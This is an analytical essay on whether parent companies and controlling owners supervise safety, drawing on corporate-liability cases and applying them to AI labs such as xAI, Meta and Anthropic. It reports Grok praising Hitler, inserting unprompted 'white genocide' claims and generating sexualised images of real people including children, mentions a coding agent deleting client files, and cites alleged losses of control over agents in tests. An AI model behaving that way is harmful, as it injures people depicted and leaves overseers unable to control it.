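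In 1988 the Madhya Pradesh High Court in India took almost the opposite view of the same relationship. It ordered Union Carbide to make an interim payment of roughly $190 million, reasoning that the company's majority stake gave it real control of the Indian company. Union Carbide appealed, but in February 1989 it settled with the government for $470 million before any court had held a full trial. More than half a million people eventually received compensation, so the settlement averaged less than $1,000 each before interest. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven of the Indian company's former managers of causing death by negligence, but no executive of the American parent ever stood trial.

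Bhopal therefore didn't settle whether a majority owner is responsible for safety. It does show that an inspection can achieve little if the owner doesn't check that the subsidiary has fixed the problems inspectors found. Union Carbide could have demanded proof of the repairs, and its 50.9 percent stake would have given it plenty of influence over managers who refused.

### The Fundão dam

On 5 November 2015, the Fundão dam in south-east Brazil collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste. The flood killed 19 people, destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and polluted the Doce river as far as the Atlantic. Samarco, an iron ore company, owned and operated the dam, and two mining groups, BHP and Vale, each owned half of Samarco. The High Court's *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd* (2025) puts the estimated cost of repair and compensation at more than $30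 billion.

More than 600,000 Brazilian claimants, including towns and businesses, sued BHP in England. Mrs Justice O'Farrell ruled against BHP in November 2025 after a 50-day trial. Many of her findings appear in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor* (2026).

The dam's original drains didn't work. Samarco sealed them after an incident in 2009, and the replacement left part of the waste waterlogged. In August 2014, part of the dam's slope failed, but Samarco kept raising the dam without properly analyzing its stability. BHP's own engineering expert agreed that the failure was a warning that should have prompted a proper analysis. O'Farrell concluded that this analysis would have shown, by September 2014 at the latest, that the dam was at serious risk of collapse.

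BHP replied that Samarco ran the dam and held the licence, that BHP's people had only used a shareholder's ordinary powers, and that some technical documents had never reached it. O'Farrell found that BHP had representatives on Samarco's committees and that its Brazilian iron ore team was "involved in the activities of Samarco at every level". In her view Samarco wasn't really independent, because "in practice, it was controlled and operated by BHP and Vale". The appeal judges noted that BHP's people could have learned through discussions what the technical documents contained.

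O'Farrell held BHP liable for negligence and under Brazilian environmental law, which doesn't require proof of fault. But she rejected an argument that controlling shareholders owe the local community a duty just because of their position. BHP lost mainly because of how its people took part in Samarco's business and what they failed to do about the dam. It was responsible even though it didn't own a majority of the shares and shared control equally with Vale.

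In May 2026 the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal on either kind of liability. A trial on damages and other remaining issues is due to start in the second half of 2027. The case offers little guidance on how an English court would treat an English lab, because both sides agreed that Brazilian law applied, as Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* points out.

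Reading the ruling as a reason for parent companies to stay away would be a mistake, or at least an exaggeration, even though the claimants used BHP's audits and risk management as evidence against it. BHP had people in a position to ask for a stability analysis after a clear warning, and the dam kept rising for another year. If they had got the work stopped in time, they might have prevented both the disaster and the lawsuit.

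### What happened when parents became harder to sue

*Bestfoods* also gave economists an unusual chance to measure how liability changes behaviour. Before the ruling, US appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary's toxic waste. Some held the parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, and others if it actually exercised control. The rest required grounds for piercing the corporate veil. The ruling therefore greatly increased parents' protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others.

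Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents had gained protection. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies, averaging about three plants each, from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants in areas where parents gained protection with plants elsewhere, before and after the ruling, allowing for differences between plants and for yearly changes affecting each parent or chemical. They looked mainly at ground pollution because that is what the clean-up law usually covers.

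Akey and Appel think emissions rose because plants spent less on pollution control. The plants made about 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to cut pollution, while their output and employment hardly changed. The rise was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak credit, which are the most likely to leave a parent with the bill. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so an unrelated local change is less likely to explain the result.

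The study gives some reason to doubt that parent companies stay away mainly because they fear liability. After *Bestfoods*, pollution rose about as much where courts had held parents liable for actual control as where courts had held them liable merely for having the power to control. In the first group, pollution might have been expected to fall, because the ruling made it safer for parents to get involved. Removing the threat of a large bill seems to have mattered more than making supervision safer. But the courts that asked about actual control often counted ordinary involvement, so parents there may not have been able to avoid liability by keeping their distance.

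The evidence is also limited because companies report their own emissions and most of the records show no ground pollution. Akey and Appel didn't measure how closely parent companies supervised their plants, and they don't claim to know whether the ruling made society worse off overall.

A related study, *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), found that lenders respond to liability too. It examines a 2008 ruling that exposed the creditors of some companies near bankruptcy to clean-up costs. Those companies then reduced their pollution, presumably because their creditors pressed them to.

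The effect on a leading AI lab might be weaker, at least for ordinary accidents. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price in November 2026, so it could pay almost any damages a court is likely to award. Limited liability would matter much more for a small lab with a rich parent, or for a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, which could cost more than any lab is worth.

### Directors' duty to monitor

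Delaware law also gives a parent's directors a reason to supervise. Since a 1996 case called *Caremark*, shareholders have been able to sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's legal risks, or who ignore serious warnings from that system. For more than twenty years, shareholders hardly ever won such cases.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made these suits more threatening. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries gave people listeria, a bacterial infection, and three died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes didn't mention them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

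In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no committee of the board was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors relied on whatever managers chose to tell them. They allegedly treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the main claim to continue. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

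Both rulings came before a trial, so neither court decided that the allegations were true. The duty is fairly easy to satisfy, because a board that sincerely tries to monitor a danger can do it badly without becoming liable. The board owes this duty to the company and its shareholders, so the families of people who died in the crashes couldn't use it to claim damages.

For a company that does little except develop AI, dangerous models are probably as central a risk as contaminated ice cream was for Blue Bell. The argument is harder to make about a parent with many businesses. Alphabet's directors also have to think about advertising, and SpaceX's about rockets. Still, a parent's board can arrange regular reports on its lab's most serious risks without doing anything that would count as running the lab under *Bestfoods*. Directors who refuse to hear about safety because they fear liability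 may therefore be taking a larger legal risk than if they asked for the reports.

### Affiliates under the state AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue total includes that of the developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, anyone it controls and anyone under the same control. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has nearly the same definition and takes effect in January 2027.

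Suppose a lab that trains such a model earns $100 million a year. If a company with $2 billion in revenue controls the lab, the lab counts as large and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If the company invests the same amount without taking control, its revenue doesn't count and the lab doesn't have those duties. The rule stops a rich parent from avoiding the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, but it also gives investors a modest reason to stop short of control. This hardly matters for the leading labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic each earn far more than $500 million on their own.

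The law counts a parent's revenue but places the duties on the developer, so a parent that hasn't trained a model or started training one has no separate duty to supervise its lab. A lab must describe how its internal governance makes sure that it follows its framework, but it doesn't have to involve its owner. The fines are also too small to change a large parent's decisions. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, he relied on older and broader laws.

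So neither state's law rewards or punishes a parent for supervising its lab. The laws may still make it harder for a parent to claim it didn't know about a safety problem. A large developer has to publish its safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A parent that chooses the lab's directors could easily ask for copies of those reports. If a similar accident followed, a court that reasoned as the English judges did in *Chandler* would probably ask what the parent should have known as well as what it knew.

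## Whether those who hold control use it for safety

Elon Musk is chairman and chief executive of SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, and he has enough votes to choose SpaceX's whole board. If he told xAI to hold back a model for three months, it's hard to see who inside the company could stop him. Mark Zuckerberg is in nearly the same position at Meta. Neither faces a hostile board or a chief executive with other plans, so their labs' safety conduct should depend largely on what the two men want.

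### Musk and Grok

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX acquired both in February 2026. Only the class of shares Musk controls can remove him as SpaceX's chief executive or chairman. In a letter that Fortune (2026) describes, investors complained that nobody can fire him unless he votes against himself.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, embarrassed the company several times in 2025. In February it told users that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Fortune (2025) reports that the engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it. When users found that Grok was also ignoring sources that accused the two men of spreading misinformation, Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions,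 and xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without permission. In July Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X for about 16 hours.

Each explanation is plausible, but by July it was fair to ask why one person or one piece of code could change a chatbot with millions of users before anyone else checked the change.

The most serious episode came in late 2025 and early 2026, when people on X asked Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters report that one group of researchers estimated Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in all. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images.

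X first responded with a warning from its safety account, which said at the start of January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, the British media regulator, then opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue. US lawmakers asked Apple and Google to drop Grok and X from their app stores. Later that month xAI said it had blocked requests for sexualised images of real people and stopped users from generating such content where it is illegal.

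The timing suggests that outside pressure was a major reason for the fix, though xAI might have acted anyway. The fix was also incomplete. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes give users more flexibility and control. It also warned that the modes could lead to exploitative images, lawsuits and the loss of access to some markets, which had already happened. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-written summary, says SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $75 billion SpaceX planned to raise from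 the public.

Former employees say xAI neglected safety because of Musk's views. One told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, and another said Musk wanted Grok to be less restrained because he saw safety as a kind of censorship (Futurism's *Safety Last*). An engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026.

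Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety", according to CryptoRank, and pointed out that Tesla and SpaceX make very safe cars and rockets without a huge separate safety department. A separate department can indeed let everyone else stop thinking about safety. But when a rocket explodes, SpaceX loses its own property in front of cameras. US aviation regulators also license each launch, and after several failed tests of the Starship rocket, they made SpaceX investigate before it could fly again. Grok's images mostly hurt other people, and xAI didn't need a licence to release the tool that made them.

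### A framework without a named decision-maker

xAI does have a written safety policy, and legal deadlines seem to have shaped it. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft and promised an update within three months, but the update took six. Weeks after it appeared, Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company had already violated it. The next version, xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), came out the day before California's AI safety law took effect and was written to comply with it. The latest one, from June 2026, borrows much of its language from a European code of practice.

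In that latest version, xAI (2026) promises to evaluate a model before releasing it, and to release it only if xAI has judged the risks "acceptable". That is a stronger promise than many companies make about their products. But the framework doesn't specify which person or committee decides what is acceptable. Musk presumably makes the final decision, since he controls the company.

A panel of seven experts gave xAI an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), down from a D six months earlier. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grade doesn't reflect the latest framework. The institute campaigns for more caution about AI, but it has no obvious grudge against Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015.

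Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and he helped to found OpenAI partly because of them. Anyone choosing a lab's owner in 2023 based on public statements about risk might well have chosen him. His company xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after it was set up as an ordinary company, but it dropped that status in May 2024.

### Zuckerberg and Meta

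At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals. One asked for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI, and another for an assessment of how its AI chatbots affect data protection. All ten failed, Barchart reports. The proposal on data oversight won 10.2 percent of the vote, and one to end Zuckerberg's extra votes won 26.5 percent, according to *Meta AGM Results*.

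Zuckerberg's votes decided only one of the two defeats. Holders of about 92 percent of the votes took part, so if he cast his 61 percent against every proposal, the other shareholders had about 31 percent. About 79 percent of their votes supported the proposal for equal voting, so his votes alone defeated it. Only about 30 percent supported the proposal on AI data, which would have lost without him. A proposal to tie executives' pay to child safety won only about 10 percent of the other shareholders' votes. Taking control away from Zuckerberg would therefore have given it to investors who mostly voted as he did on AI data and child safety, though some may have shared the concerns but disliked the proposals.

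Meta's policy on releasing model weights has changed considerably without any change in who controls the company. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued in an essay that companies should release weights openly, partly because outsiders could then inspect the models. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so it could not withdraw them or see how people used them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Its April 2026 safety framework treats open release as one option, along with internal use and closed release.

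The change probably makes a dangerous model easier to contain. It also keeps an expensive model out of competitors' hands, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more to Zuckerberg. Other shareholders could not have prevented either policy.

The Future of Life Institute raised Meta's grade from D to D+ and its rank from sixth to fourth of the companies assessed, mainly because the new framework explains the threats in more detail. But the institute lists Meta among four labs that weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and it criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Meta told the institute that it is writing a procedure for staff to report safety problems anonymously. The reports would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk,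 none of whom is independent of Zuckerberg.

### What happens when the owner changes

Musk and Zuckerberg have controlled their labs from the start, so nobody can observe how the same labs would behave under someone else. Economists can compare the same business under different owners in industries where private equity firms buy existing companies. These firms raise money from investors, borrow more, buy whole companies and usually try to sell them at a profit within a few years. They have plenty of control and a strong financial motive, so one might expect them to cut spending on safety.

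Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies listed on the US stock market. They used government survey data to follow individual workplaces before and after the buyouts. Injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, and stayed lower. The companies also committed fewer violations of federal safety rules.

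An owner could lower reported injury rates without making anyone safer, by closing dangerous workplaces or frightening employees out of reporting injuries. But most of the job cuts after the buyouts were at workplaces that were already fairly safe. An earlier draft of the paper, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), also found that injury rates didn't fall more where companies cut more jobs, which makes both explanations less likely.

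Safer workplaces seem to have benefited the new owners. In *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts*, Blumberg quotes a former private equity executive who said that safety improves morale, reduces turnover and affects wage negotiations. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is often a profitable way for a private equity firm to sell.

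In nursing homes, by contrast, private equity ownership raised patients' risk of dying by 11 percent, according to *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024). The study covered patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, about 111 would die under private equity ownership.

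A simple comparison of death rates would have hidden the increase in deaths, because nursing homes owned by private equity tended to admit healthier patients. The researchers therefore used the distance from patients' homes to nursing homes, which affects where people go but presumably not how ill they are. The result applies to patients whose choice depended on distance, so it may not hold for everyone. Penn LDI points out that many of the other nursing homes were also run for profit, which helped the researchers separate the effect of private equity from the ordinary profit motive. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated the increase at 10 percent, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

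*How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (NBER, 2021) found that nursing homes under private equity had fewer caregivers and paid higher management fees. Constantine Yannelis, one of the economists, had expected better results because private equity firms are often good at running businesses. He told Quartz that the owner's interests differed from the patient's. An injured factory worker can quit, demand higher pay or warn other applicants, but a frail patient often can't move, and the family may never know whether another nurse would have made a difference. The government pays for much of the care either way.

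But private equity ownership may not fully explain the fall in workplace injuries. The 2018 draft found no fall at companies that were already private before the buyout, and it linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from the stock market's pressure for quick results. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found a matching pattern in American coal mines, where safety got worse under listed companies, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most. The decline was also concentrated in mines where the previous private owner had strong local ties. Owners who know the miners' families may have non-financial reasons to care about accidents.

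Pressure for quick results is a little worrying for Anthropic now that it is listed. Its founders' votes protect them from being replaced, which should weaken that pressure, but its staff and investors still watch the share price.

### A foundation that used its votes

Foundation control might help if the trouble is an owner's interest in money. Foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-controlled companies borrow less, replace managers less often and survive longer than others. A patient owner should find it easier to accept a three-month delay. But the study measured how long-term the companies' behaviour was, and a company can plan decades ahead while still harming outsiders.

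The Novo Nordisk Foundation shows that a foundation can use its power decisively. Its holding company has 77 percent of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, though it owns only about 28 percent of the company. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and the foundation thought the board had been too slow to respond. The board offered to add a few new members while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much bigger change. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the board and the foundation couldn't agree.

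Novo Nordisk's board called a shareholders' meeting for 14 November. The company reported that day that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors had stepped down at the meeting. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive, replaced Lund. The change took 24 days. According to BioSpace, Sørensen told investors that the foundation did not want to govern the company this way in future and that he planned to stay for two or three years.

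OpenAI's nonprofit board also had full legal control in 2023, but it couldn't sustain its dismissal of the chief executive for a week. The Danish foundation was much better prepared. It had a respected replacement ready and explained what it wanted. Employees also didn't threaten to leave. The foundation's aim probably helped too, because other shareholders and most of the staff also wanted better commercial results. It might have met far more resistance if it had replaced seven directors to delay a profitable drug.

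The Novo Nordisk Foundation's reasons were commercial even though nobody owns it. It funds research grants partly from Novo Nordisk's dividends, so it has less money to give if the company weakens. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar interest, since most of its wealth is OpenAI stock. Anthropic's trust avoids this problem because it has no economic stake. But removing the profit motive doesn't guarantee good conduct, since government-owned water utilities in the US broke health rules more often than private ones.

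### When harm costs the owner money

Most of these cases fit the explanation that owners protect safety when they can see the harm and it costs them money. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and reduces the chance of an accident by *d*. The accident would cause harm worth *H*, and the owner expects to bear a fraction *f* of it. An owner who cares only about money takes the precaution if *d* × *f* × *H* is greater than *C*.

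For example, a lab could spend $30 million to cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. This is worthwhile for society because it prevents $100 million of harm on average. But it is worthwhile for the owner only if they would bear more than 30 percent of the harm. An owner who would bear a tenth saves only $10 million on average, so they don't pay for the precaution. The owner's share, *f*, is even lower when nobody notices the harm or can trace it to the lab.

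| Case | Who was hurt | What it cost the owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies after buyouts | Employees | Turnover, higher wages and possibly a worse sale | Injuries fell by 11 to 15 percent |
| Nursing homes after buyouts | Patients | Probably little, while fewer staff saved money | Deaths rose by 11 percent |
| Coal mines under listed companies | Miners | Something, but shareholders could probably see output more easily than danger | Safety got worse |
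| Grok's images | People in the photographs, many of them not customers | Little at first, then investigations, lawsuits and lost markets | xAI added restrictions after the outcry |

The coal mines are hard for the theory to explain because miners are employees, so their injuries should cost the company much as factory injuries do. The theory fits the mines only if shareholders couldn't see the danger and managers preferred the extra output. It also doesn't account for owners who act on their values. Anthropic's founders delayed a training run in 2026 largely for other people's benefit, although the share price rose, so they didn't have to choose between safety and money. Google's leaders accepted the Pentagon's terms despite protests from hundreds of employees, which fits the theory if they expected the protests to cost less than losing the contract.

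The explanation suggests that owners of AI labs will be fairly careful about failures that annoy customers. A lab whose coding agent deletes a client's files will lose the client. Owners have much less reason to prevent harm to those who never use the product, such as someone whose photograph a stranger uploads or a hospital hit by a cyberattack. A lab may therefore seem safer to its customers than it is for everyone else.

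An engineered pandemic would endanger Musk and Zuckerberg like anyone else, which gives them a reason to use their control for safety. But if a risky release makes an owner $20 billion richer and slightly raises the chance of a disaster for 8 billion people, the owner gets a large share of the gain and bears a tiny share of the danger. An owner might also sincerely believe that the danger is small or that a rival would be more reckless, and control makes it easier to act on that belief without convincing anyone else.

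Experience wouldn't correct the mistake quickly. A factory owner sees injuries every month and can learn which machines are dangerous, but a lab's owner might not see clear evidence that a model can help someone cause a pandemic until one happens. Near misses, such as the 80 or more times that OpenAI allegedly lost control of agents during tests, could provide an earlier warning. Large labs have to report the most serious ones to California, but the law's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't persuade the owner in the example to spend $30 million.
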